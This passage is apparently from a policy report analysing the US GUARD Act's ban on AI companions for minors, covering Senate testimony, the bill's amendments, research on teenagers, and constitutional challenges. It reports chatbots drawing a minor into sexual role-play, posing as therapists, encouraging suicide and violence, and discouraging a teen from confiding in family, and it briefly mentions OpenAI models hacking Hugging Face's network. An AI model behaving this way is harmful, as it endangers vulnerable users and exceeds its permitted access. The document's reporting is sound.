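| Main dangers | Loss of control, scheming, weapons, attacks on infrastructure, harm to liberties and jobs | Advanced cyber capabilities | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, alignment, unintended hacking |
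| Timing | Mainly before release | Up to 30 days of government access | During training and use |
| Penalty for refusing | At least $1 million a day | None | None |

Unlike the bill, the accord applies while a company is still training a model and includes a promise to prevent unintended hacking. If OpenAI had kept that promise in July, its models would not have broken into Hugging Face's network.

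But the accord lets each company choose and pay its own auditor, and it covers only the developers that signed it. Under S. 2938, the testers would work for the government, and every developer above the threshold would be legally required to take part. A developer that joined the Energy Department's program 30 days late would owe at least $30 million, while the accord imposes no fine for hiring an auditor late.

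## How the GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, S. 3062, on October 28, 2025, a month after the AI Risk Evaluation Act. The GUARD Act would bar anyone under 18 from using AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a lasting personal or emotional relationship with the user. Companies would have to check users' ages to enforce the ban. The senators rewrote the bill before the Judiciary Committee approved it in April 2026. The original required an age check for nearly everyone who used a chatbot, but the new version requires one only for companions. Its reach therefore depends on which chatbots count as companions, which the text leaves partly unclear.

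### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages with rules for staff on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual," according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. In one example of an acceptable reply, a chatbot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

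Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the passages were errors that contradicted the company's policies, which banned sexual role-play with minors. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently.

Blumenthal and Blackburn had already written to Meta in April about press reports that its chatbots held sexual conversations with minors. Blackburn later quoted an unnamed Meta spokesman who had called the use described in those reports "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical." The document did not show how often such conversations took place, but Meta's own staff had written examples of them into the rules, which made the spokesman's claim hard to defend.

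On August 15, Hawley (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg that his crime subcommittee would investigate. He demanded every draft of the rules, and documents showing who had approved them and who had decided to change them. He also asked what Meta did when it did not know a user's age.

### What the parents told the senators

A month later, on September 16, three parents who were suing AI companies testified before Hawley's subcommittee. The transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

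Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, lost her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to suicide in 2024. He spent his last months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. Garcia said the chatbots had drawn him into sexual role-play, posed as romantic partners and claimed to be licensed psychotherapists. When he confided suicidal thoughts, they never told him that they were not human or that he should talk to a person who could help. She filed a wrongful death suit against the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She said the company had refused to let her see her son's final messages, claiming they were trade secrets.

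The second parent, who testified as Jane Doe, had sued the same defendants. Her teenage son downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when the app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. Within months he was having panic attacks and harming himself. The family had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and he had no social media. Doe said the chatbots sent him sexual messages, turned him against his parents and their church, and described killing his parents as an understandable response to their screen-time limits. By the time of the hearing he was living in a treatment center. According to Doe, the company forced her case into arbitration under a contract that capped its liability at $100 and that her son supposedly accepted at 15.

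Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, at 16. Adam had used ChatGPT, which his parents thought of as a study tool. Raine said it began as a homework helper, became a confidant and finally encouraged his son toward suicide. Over six months it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and discouraged him from letting his family see how badly he was doing. Klobuchar pointed out that ChatGPT had also referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times, but it continued the conversation when he ignored the advice. The Raines had sued OpenAI.

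Hawley had invited Zuckerberg and other company executives, but none of them came, so the senators heard only the families' side. No court had yet decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths or injuries. No court will decide that in Garcia's suit, because Google and Character Technologies settled with her in January 2026 (Browning, 2026). The senators did see some of the messages sent to Doe's son, which Hawley displayed on posters. The messages are strong evidence of what these products wrote to a child in distress, but they cannot establish by themselves how much of his illness the products caused.

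On the day of the hearing, the parents of a 13-year-old who had died by suicide filed another suit against Character.AI, IAPP reported.

Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked each witness to name one thing that would make a difference. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, asked for "robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." Garcia wanted age verification that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association asked for frequent reminders that a chatbot is not human and a ban on chatbots calling themselves therapists. Doe wanted companies to test products and build in safeguards before releasing them. She had earlier asked Congress to protect families' right to go to court.

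Raine thought controls for children would not be enough. He told Britt that he did not want a 20-year-old "to be talked to the way my son was" either, and that the companies could fix the problem for everyone. He said ChatGPT already shut down some politically sensitive conversations, so OpenAI could make it shut down conversations about suicide.

Six weeks later, the senators built their bill around Torney's two proposals and Prinstein's reminders. They left out safety testing and the right to sue, even though Hawley had said at the end of the hearing that letting victims sue should be the first reform. He and other senators sought that right through separate bills.

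Blumenthal told the witnesses that his 2023 framework with Hawley might cover the harms they described, but that these harms demanded "action on its own as a separate issue." In April 2026, he traced the GUARD Act to both the hearing and the framework, according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. The Act specifies the strict limits on generative AI for children that the framework had requested only in general terms, but it omits the license and oversight body that the senators had once wanted.

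### From a draft to a bill

In October, Hawley sent a draft to other Senate offices and advocacy groups. Axios' *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill* reported that the draft would ban companions for minors, require companions to disclose that they are not human, and create new crimes for companies. A person familiar with the plan told Axios that proposals aimed specifically at harm to children "can go the distance." The senators therefore had a tactical reason to write a narrow bill, in addition to the parents' testimony.

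Hawley introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act at a press conference with Blumenthal, Britt, two more Democrats and several parents. His office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025) described the new crimes as applying to companies that "knowingly" give minors companions that solicit or produce sexual content. But the bill's text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *S3062 GUARD Act 2025* (2025), applied the crimes to every kind of chatbot and included companies that acted with reckless disregard, which means ignoring a serious risk without intending the harm.

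Hawley wrote a replacement text, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), for the committee's markup on April 30, 2026. The committee approved it unanimously, and Grassley reported the bill to the full Senate on May 11. The official print, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), shows the original text struck out, followed by the replacement.

| | As introduced, October 2025 | As reported, May 2026 |
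|---|---|---|
| Who needs an account and an age check | Every chatbot user | Users of AI companions |
| What minors may not use | AI companions | AI companions |
| How the bill identifies a companion | By what its design encourages or facilitates | By how it behaves toward the user |
| Proof of age | Government ID or another reliable method | ID; age records from a bank, operating system or app store; or another reasonable method |
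| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of a conversation |
| Crime on sexual content | A chatbot poses a risk of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct | A chatbot engages minors in such conduct, or describes or simulates it to them erotically |
| Crime on self-harm and violence | A chatbot encourages, promotes or coerces it, whatever the user's age | A chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors to do it |
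| Maximum penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| US attorney general's powers | Subpoenas and any regulations needed to carry out the act | Narrower regulations, with no subpoena power |

The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026) reported after the vote that the bill would make all chatbots verify a user's age, but it was describing the version the committee had just replaced.

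### Accounts and age checks

The original bill would have required an account to use a general chatbot, which would have ended anonymous use. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have had to freeze every existing account until its owner completed an age check. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users worldwide in October 2025, according to PYMNTS, so the freeze would have locked out a large part of the American public at once, including people who used the software only for work.

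The reported version keeps the freeze but applies it only to AI companions. Suppose a 40-year-old has an account on a companion app when the law takes effect. The company must freeze the account until it classifies him as an adult, perhaps using proof of age from his phone's app store, which has already checked his driver's license. The company must check his age again periodically, though the bill does not set an interval.

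The longer list of acceptable proofs changes less than it appears to. The original text already allowed any "commercially reasonable" method that could reliably and accurately identify adults, and a bank's or app store's records might well have qualified. Naming these records makes it clearer to companies that they can use them. The senators also lowered the standard to "reasonable certainty" and dropped a strange rule that every user had to go through every check the company used. A company can now estimate most users' ages from their faces and ask for ID only in doubtful cases, which the old rule would have prevented.

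Neither version lets a company rely on a birth date the user types in, or treat someone as an adult because she shares an IP address with one.

Both versions tell companies to collect as little personal data as possible for the age check, encrypt it when they send it, and keep it no longer than necessary. Companies may hire a contractor to check ages but remain responsible for the result. The reported version also bars contractors with close ties to countries listed in federal law, which are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company may not share or transfer age-verification data to "any other entity," a rule that is hard to reconcile with the use of contractors. A company could avoid most of the problem by sending users straight to the contractor and getting back only a yes or no.

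The ban applies when the age check "determines that an individual is a minor." The company must then lock the minor out of the companion, and neither version of the bill lets parents consent on the minor's behalf. If a 16-year-old gets past a reasonable check by using her older sister's ID, the company has probably not violated the ban by letting her in.

### What every chatbot would have to disclose

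Both versions apply the notice rules to general chatbots as well as companions. A chatbot must disclose at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system and not a human being, and it may not claim to be human if a user asks. It also may not present itself as a licensed therapist, doctor, lawyer or other professional, which Garcia said Character.AI's chatbots had done with her son.

The original also required chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. Garcia described children having four-hour conversations with chatbots, which would have required about eight notices under the original but require only one under the reported version. Some apps keep a single thread going for months, and the bill does not define when a conversation begins, so a company could argue that it had to give the notice only once.

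The bill still requires a chatbot to tell users at "reasonably regular intervals" that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that they should consult a licensed professional. A user who confides in a chatbot for an evening would therefore see several reminders that it is not a therapist but perhaps only one that it is not a person. A student using it for math homework would see the same warnings about professional services. A more sensible rule would require regular reminders that the chatbot is not human during long personal conversations, which is close to what Prinstein requested, and the professional warning only when a user asks for that kind of advice.

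### Crimes and fines

The bill would create two federal crimes punishable only by a fine, one about sexual content and the other about self-harm and violence. In both versions of the bill, these crimes cover general chatbots as well as companions.

Under the original bill, a company could have committed the sexual-content crime by recklessly releasing a chatbot that "poses a risk" of encouraging minors to engage in, describe or simulate sexually explicit conduct. Almost any chatbot poses some risk of this, because users keep finding ways around safety rules. Under the reported version, the crime applies only if the chatbot actually engages minors in such conduct, or describes, simulates or makes it available to them in an erotic way. This is fairer to a developer that has taken precautions. It also covers a chatbot that sends a child sexual descriptions without asking for anything in return,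 which the original might have missed.

The crime on self-harm and violence originally protected users of any age, but the reported version protects only minors, so it would not cover the 20-year-old whom Raine had in mind. The senators also replaced "encourages" and "promotes" with "solicits" and "induces." Doe's son read in a chatbot's message that killing his parents would be an understandable response to their rules. A prosecutor could have called that encouragement, but it would be harder to prove that the chatbot had solicited a homicide. The same difficulty could arise when a chatbot discourages a suicidal teenager from seeking help without urging him to kill himself.

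Prosecutors might prove recklessness with the kind of evidence Torney described in his testimony. His organization, Common Sense Media, had tested Meta's chatbot with accounts registered to 14-year-olds, and only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide led to appropriate help. He said the organization gave Meta its findings and heard back only from the team that handles bad publicity. If the bill were law, a company that received such a report and changed nothing would have trouble claiming that it did not know of the danger. The prosecutor would still have to show that the chatbot had induced minors to harm themselves, not just failed to help them.

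The reported version also narrows who can commit the crimes. The original covered anyone who designed, developed or made available a chatbot, while the new text covers only those who make one publicly available. If a startup builds a companion app on a model rented from a large lab, the startup, but probably not the lab, would be responsible for the app.

Violations of the rules on accounts, notices and the ban carry civil penalties of up to $250,000 each, up from $100,000 in the original version. The increase matters less than how a court would count violations. If a companion app let in 1,000 minors without checking their ages, the maximum penalty would be $250 million if each child counted as a separate violation, but only $250,000, a trivial sum for a large company, if the failure to check ages counted as a single violation. The bill says only that each violation "shall be considered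 a separate violation," which does not settle how to count them.

### Who would enforce the rules

The US attorney general could sue for civil penalties, restitution, or a court order requiring a company to comply. State attorneys general could also sue, but only for a court order to stop a violation. Neither version of the bill would let a state collect fines, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote that federal and state officials would both enforce them.

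Families could not sue under the bill. If a companion app ignored the ban and a 14-year-old came to harm, the parents would have to persuade an attorney general to act or sue under other laws. The bill also would not stop the company from forcing the parents' lawsuit into arbitration, as Doe said Character Technologies had done. The senators' training-data bill, by contrast, would let authors sue if their books ended up in a training set, and it would ban forced arbitration.

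The original bill allowed the attorney general to write any regulations necessary to carry out the law. The reported version forbids regulations that impose a requirement the law does not "expressly" authorize, or that deal with AI development and operation generally. The attorney general therefore could not bring back the 30-minute notice or extend age checks to every chatbot. The reported version also drops the power to issue subpoenas under the act, so investigators would have to use their powers under other laws, or sue the company and then seek its documents.

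States could keep and enforce any law that protects chatbot users at least as well as the federal one. When Axios reported on the draft, California had just adopted a law requiring operators to tell minors that a chatbot is not human. That rule could stay in force, and a state could go further, for example by requiring a notice every ten minutes or letting parents sue.

### Two definitions of a companion

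Under the GUARD Act, only a chatbot can count as an AI companion. Both versions of the bill define a chatbot as software that accepts open-ended input and produces adaptive responses not fully written in advance. The bill excludes software that gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. An airline's booking assistant that can discuss only flights is probably excluded, though the bill does not define "contextualized replies."

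Under the original bill, a chatbot was an AI companion if it gave adaptive, human-like responses and its design served to "encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, therapeutic communication, or other interpersonal or emotional interaction. The word "facilitate" was a problem because even a chatbot designed to summarize documents makes a simulated friendship possible if it can hold a natural conversation.

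The reported version looks at what a chatbot does. The chatbot must act in a way that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user." It must also do at least one of the following:

- respond persistently in ways that suggest affection for the user or attachment to her;
- engage in interactions that involve "emotional disclosures from the user"; or
- present a persistent identity, persona or character and hold itself out as a sentient being, fictional character or "social entity."

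The opening condition narrows the definition considerably. A customer-service chatbot is unlikely to count as a companion, because apologizing for a late parcel does not simulate a sustained relationship. EFF thought such a chatbot might become a companion by responding sympathetically to an angry customer, but it quoted only the items about emotional disclosures and personas and did not discuss the opening condition. A program that can discuss only parcels may not even meet the bill's definition of a chatbot.

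### One teenager and three chatbots

The two versions of the bill differ, for example, in how they would treat a 16-year-old who opens a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT for help with algebra.

Under the original version of the GUARD Act, a chatbot company freezes a teenager's account until it can establish her age. If she has no passport or driver's license, she may have to undergo something like a face scan, even though the bill allows minors to use ordinary chatbots. Once the company classifies her as a minor, it has to decide whether its assistant is a companion. If the design "facilitates" emotional interaction, she loses all access, even for help with algebra. EFF warned that teenagers might no longer be able to get homework help from chatbots as a result. A company could build a separate version for schoolwork that declines personal conversation, but a cautious one might ban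 minors instead.

Under the reported version, she would see the notices but could probably use the assistant without an account or an age check, because explaining algebra does not simulate a relationship. Hawley told the committee that companies could still offer children chatbots for learning and leisure, and he called the bill's approach "very modest," according to Duball in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. The bill's text supports him when a child uses a chatbot only for homework.

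Now suppose she talks every night on a role-play app to a character who acts as her boyfriend. Both versions of the bill ban this. The app meets the original definition because its design encourages simulated companionship, and it meets the new one because the character persists from night to night, expresses affection and keeps up a relationship. The company freezes her account when the law takes effect, and she cannot unlock it because she cannot prove she is an adult.

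The bill's coverage of other kinds of role-play is less certain. In a fantasy game on the same app, she might question an innkeeper about a missing sword. The innkeeper is a persistent fictional character, but if he only hands out clues, the game does not simulate a sustained relationship with her. The original definition would probably have banned the game anyway, since its design facilitates simulated interpersonal interaction. The new definition probably allows it, unless the innkeeper becomes a friend who asks about her day. An app with thousands of user-made characters would have difficulty telling these cases apart, and the easiest way to comply would be to keep minors out of the whole app.

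The third case begins with the algebra assistant. One night she tells it that her friends have stopped speaking to her, and it answers kindly. The assistant stores past conversations, and a week later it asks whether things have improved. Soon she talks to it about her feelings most evenings.

The original bill would at least have ensured that the company knew her age. The assistant would probably have counted as a companion, because the company had given it a memory and a warm manner, which facilitate emotional interaction. The company could argue that it had designed a general tool and not a friend.

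Under the reported version, the assistant clearly engages with her emotional disclosures, but it is less clear whether it simulates a "sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction." If "sustained" applies only to the relationship, a single sympathetic exchange could be enough. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, omits the word and describes companions as those that "simulate interpersonal relationships or emotional interactions." If "sustained" applies to both, one kind answer is not enough, but weeks of confiding in the assistant probably are.

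The text also leaves open whether the companion label applies to a whole product or only to a particular user's conversations. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, PYMNTS reported. Presumably many more tell it about less serious troubles. If a product counts as a companion because it sustains emotional conversations with some users, then ChatGPT is one, and all its users would need an age check. On that reading, the bill would be nearly as broad as the version the senators abandoned.

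If the label instead applies to each user's conversations, the assistant is a companion for this girl but not for her classmate who asks it only about algebra. The company must then work out when homework help has turned into a relationship and check her age at that point, though she may already have been confiding in the assistant for weeks.

A court could also decide that a general assistant is never a companion, however people use it. The Fulcrum reported that the bill distinguishes companions from chatbots like ChatGPT, and some senators may have understood it that way. But the text does not exempt general assistants, and under this reading the ban would not cover Adam Raine, whose father testified that ChatGPT had become his son's closest companion within a few months. The crime of inducing a minor to commit suicide would still apply to a case like his, but only after the harm and only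 if prosecutors could prove the company's knowledge or recklessness.

A company could try to avoid the question of whether its assistant is a companion by changing how it treats users who have not proved they are adults. The assistant could stop remembering their personal matters, respond briefly when they confide in it, and direct them to a parent or counselor. A girl who used it for algebra help could continue without an age check. Prinstein told the senators that a chatbot should respond to warning signs similarly, by telling the user to talk to a human. But the bill does not state that these changes would be enough, and the attorney general may not have the power to declare them sufficient. A regulation defining a companion could help carry out the ban, but a newly covered company would object that the law had not expressly authorized the requirement.

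The U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act 2.0* (2026), a bill published in July 2026 by Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, applies a narrower test to chatbots that simulate relationships, based on whether that is the product's "primary purpose." This test would be much easier for companies to apply, and it would cover the boyfriend app. But friendship is not the primary purpose of a general assistant, so the test would probably miss the girl's evening conversations, and Adam's. Hawley and Blumenthal could keep their broader definition and make it workable by letting companies skip age checks for general assistants, as long as they prevented the assistants from carrying on continuing emotional relationships with anyone whose age they had not verified.

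## The dispute over the GUARD Act and its progress in Congress

The GUARD Act has gone further in Congress than the senators' other two 2025 bills and has been pending a vote of the full Senate since May 2026. Opponents argue that it would take away adults' anonymity, override parents and violate the First Amendment. Researchers have good evidence that AI companions can respond badly to children, but they know much less about how often this causes harm, and they have not tested whether a ban would help.

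### What research shows about teenagers and companions

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions vary widely, partly because researchers ask about different things. Common Sense Media, whose representative had asked the senators for a ban, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. Its report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, found that 72 percent had tried a companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. One in three had used companions for social interaction and relationships, which K-12 Dive noted included romance, emotional support and conversation practice.

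Supporters of the bill sometimes overstate what these numbers show. In *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), published by Senator Hawley's office, Senator Peter Welch said that nearly three-quarters of young people were turning to unregulated chatbots, "with alarming consequences." His figure matches the share of teenagers who had ever tried an AI companion. Most of those who had used one in the Common Sense survey still spent more time with their real friends.

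The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers that autumn and got much lower figures for the uses that worry the senators most. About 64 percent used some kind of chatbot, but only 9 percent used Character.AI, and 12 percent had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. The United States has about 21 million people aged 13 to 17. The ban would affect roughly 2 million of them if only apps like Character.AI count as companions, and about 15 million if the law counted everything that teenagers in the Common Sense survey called a companion.

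Several groups have tested the products by posing as children. In 2025, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, which campaign for children's safety online, had adults talk to Character.AI's chatbots for 50 hours through accounts registered to minors. *Darling Please Come Back Soon* reports 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes. The groups chose their own definition of harm and the testers could steer the conversations, so an ordinary child might see far fewer such messages. Even so, the chatbots sent these messages to users who had told the company they were children.

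Brewster and colleagues (2025) reported a more controlled test in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. Posing as teenagers, they told 25 chatbots about suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault or drug use. General assistants responded appropriately in 83 percent of the conversations and companion chatbots in 22 percent. The test was small, and companies change their models often, but the gap is large enough to support the senators' decision to treat companions more strictly than other chatbots.

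There is also some evidence of benefit. McBain and colleagues (2025), in the same journal, surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. About 13 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93 percent of those found it helpful. The survey did not assess the quality of the advice, and it covered chatbots in general.

The better experiments have used adults. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion, but the researchers followed participants for a week at most. Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

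None of this research tests a ban. A ban's effect would depend on what teenagers did after losing their AI companions. They might see more of their friends, or they might confide in a general assistant or find a foreign app that doesn't comply with American law. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for American minors in late 2025, so researchers could study the effect by comparing its former users aged 16 and 17 with users aged 18 and 19 who kept their access.

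### Identity checks and cautious companies

EFF still opposes the bill, though it welcomed the committee's decision to limit age checks to companions. Its main objection to the original bill was that everyone would have to identify themselves to use a chatbot. EFF argued that companies holding ID records attract hackers, and that survivors of abuse, dissidents and undocumented immigrants often avoid services that ask who they are. It also pointed out that anyone the software wrongly judged to be a minor would have no right to appeal.

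The amended bill affects fewer adults but does not reduce the risk to each of them. People tell AI companions things they would not tell a friend, so a leak linking names to accounts could be more damaging than one from a shop. EFF added that millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank. The longer list of accepted proofs of age helps some of them. For example, a 22-year-old whose age a face scan estimates as 16 could use her phone's app-store record instead.

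Supporters can reply that the bill limits what companies collect and how long they keep it, but this only partly answers the privacy objection, because companies must also repeat the age checks periodically. (The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that users would have to produce proof every time they talked to a companion, which the bill does not require.) The senators could meet most of the objection by requiring companies to rely on a yes-or-no answer about a user's age from a phone or contractor wherever such an answer is available. This would not address EFF's view that no method of age verification is safe.

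EFF's other main concern is that companies will exclude more young people than the law requires. A small developer that is unsure whether its storytelling app counts as a companion may decide that losing its young customers is better than risking a penalty of $250,000 per violation. "Companies won't parse small distinctions," EFF wrote in a blog post that The Record quoted.

Hawley answered that companies may still offer children chatbots for learning and leisure. The bill allows this, but a nervous company might choose not to. He also told the committee that the bill would not affect schools' use of chatbots. Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, saw a "gray area," according to K-12 Dive, because some tutoring tools take on a persona. Washington and Oregon addressed this problem by exempting educational tools in their own chatbot laws. A similar exemption would be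 more useful to schools than Hawley's assurance.

### Parental controls instead of a ban

The GUARD Act would give parents no say in whether their child may use an AI companion. EFF gave two examples of uses that parents might want to allow but the bill would prohibit: an isolated teenager practices social interaction with a companion, and a parent deployed in the military sets one up to tell stories to a young daughter.

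The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, based its case on this point. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* argued that maturity differs between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old, and even between two 16-year-olds, and that parents can judge it better than Congress. It also claimed that most young people use companions as a tool and do not confuse them with friends. The surveys partly support this, but the children in the lawsuits that prompted the bill were not typical users, and a safety law has to protect them too.

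ITIF's alternative is a "child flag," which Ambrose (2026) described in more detail in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. A parent setting up a phone would mark it as a child's, and the phone would signal this to every app and website. Those with age-restricted content would have to block the user. Adults would not have to prove anything. Ambrose also wanted platforms to offer parents time limits, privacy settings and content filters, and wanted chatbots to handle conversations about suicide better.

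The child flag is an inexpensive and private way to enforce an age limit, and the senators could use it alongside their own checks. It has a serious weakness as a replacement for those checks because it works only if a parent turns it on. The families who testified in September 2025 show how much parents can miss. Jane Doe was already using some parental controls, and better ones might have alerted her. Matthew Raine thought of ChatGPT as a study tool and would have had little reason to turn controls on.

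The sponsors have made two more arguments for a firm rule. Chris Coons, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, told colleagues that AI is developing faster than social media did, leaving Congress "even less time" to act, Duball reported. Blake Moore, the Utah Republican who leads the House version, said the bill would lead minors to interact more in person, which is plausible but untested. The bill's supporters also include the National Parents Union, the Family Research Council, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and RAINN, which works against sexual violence. Conservative and liberal groups seldom agree on technology law, and their agreement on this bill has helped it more than any study has.

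Switching to parental controls would not satisfy all the critics. In July 2026, EFF also attacked the CHATBOT Act, the main bill built on such controls, in Mullin (2026), *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed the bill too, arguing that parents should use the tools they already have, according to Casper (2026), *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*.

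### Would the ban survive in court?

ITIF predicted that courts would strike down the GUARD Act because it restricts a wide range of speech and is not content-neutral. The senators' best precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. In June 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 in that case to uphold a Texas law that requires a website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors.

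Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no First Amendment right to such material, so a state may keep it from them, and that the power to set an age limit includes the power to ask for proof of age. Adults have a right to the material, but he concluded that the check burdens that right only incidentally. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The three dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it.

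Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cited the Texas case, *Paxton*, in August 2026 to support a bill on pornography sites, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. He did not cite it for the chatbot bills he presented at the same meeting. The case would help defend the GUARD Act's criminal provision on sexual content, and probably age checks on an app that mainly offers sexual role-play.

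It is much less helpful for other companions, because Thomas's argument started from a lawful age limit on the material. A 15-year-old might talk to a character who comforts her after a bad day at school. That conversation is not sexual, and minors generally have a right to hear speech that is not obscene for them. If Congress cannot keep the conversation from her, it cannot justify checking adults' ages to do so.

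A court might therefore turn to *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court refused to recognize a new category of speech that the state could keep from children, and applied strict scrutiny. California's studies showed at best a correlation between games and aggression. The industry's voluntary ratings already helped parents, and the Court did not think the remaining gap in parents' control justified a law.

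The GUARD Act would have trouble passing the same test. The research on minors and AI companions does not establish that companions cause harm across the population, and the sponsors have relied mostly on individual tragedies. In court, a company could also cite the parental controls in a competing bill, the CHATBOT Act, as a less restrictive way to protect children.

The government could argue that a companion is a product and that Congress is regulating how it behaves. Unlike a video game, the argument would go, a companion can remember what a child confided last week and send her messages asking her to come back. In May 2025, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, and the case settled before an appeals court could consider either point.

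The bill's wording makes the product argument harder to make. A chatbot can qualify as a companion by responding in ways that suggest affection, and a court would have to read what it says to decide whether it does. The senators could strengthen the law by targeting features such as messages that discourage a child from logging off. This approach would be less simple than a ban but easier to defend. The ban is the part of the bill most likely to fail in court. The rule that a chatbot must disclose that it is not human is considerably safer.

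### What companies and states did meanwhile

The day after the senators introduced the GUARD Act, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Deniz Demir, its head of safety engineering, told the ABA Journal that the company began removing the feature for American minors in November 2025 and was extending the change to other countries. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

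These decisions support the senators' case that a ban is feasible, because Character.AI, whose main product was AI companions, locked out its young users and stayed in business. They also make the ban somewhat less urgent, and a court applying *Brown* might treat them like the video game ratings. But Character.AI acted while bereaved parents were suing it. A small or foreign app that nobody has sued is under less pressure, and Character.AI or Meta could readmit teenagers at any time. On balance, the companies' changes strengthen the case for a national rule but not necessarily for an outright ban.

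The states moved faster than Congress. Five passed chatbot laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* reports that twelve passed laws on companion chatbots in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* shows that legislators had introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November.

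Most states chose to regulate AI companions rather than ban them. All the laws that MultiState reviewed require reminders that the user is talking to an AI, and some states require them every hour for minors. California's 2025 law also requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to keep sexually explicit material from minors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Washington's law addresses the senators' main concern more directly by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop companions from forming prolonged emotional relationships with minors.

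In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that came closer to a ban. It would have kept AI companions from children unless companies could rule out certain harms, and Newsom said it might end minors' use of chatbots altogether. On September 10, 2026, he signed a different package that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York went further than most states and banned AI companions for minors on social media platforms, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

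ITIF sees all this state activity as a reason to oppose the GUARD Act, which would leave stronger state laws in place and so would not end the patchwork. But the patchwork also gives families in states without a chatbot law a reason to want a federal minimum. The state laws do weaken the senators' case in one respect, because they take a less drastic approach, and Congress could watch the results for a year or two before choosing a ban. New York's rule would make the comparison more useful.

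Industry lobbying may undermine that comparison. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have been trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. If state laws exempt general assistants, they will provide little evidence about the chatbots that most teenagers use.

### From five sponsors to the Senate calendar

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act with four cosponsors, Blumenthal, Katie Britt, Mark Warner and Chris Murphy. On December 10, 2025, he announced seven more. Three are conservative Republicans (Tom Cotton of Arkansas, James Lankford of Oklahoma and Mike Lee of Utah) and four are Democrats (Welch, Mark Kelly and Ruben Gallego of Arizona, and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire). The bill had nineteen cosponsors by the time ITIF published its criticism.

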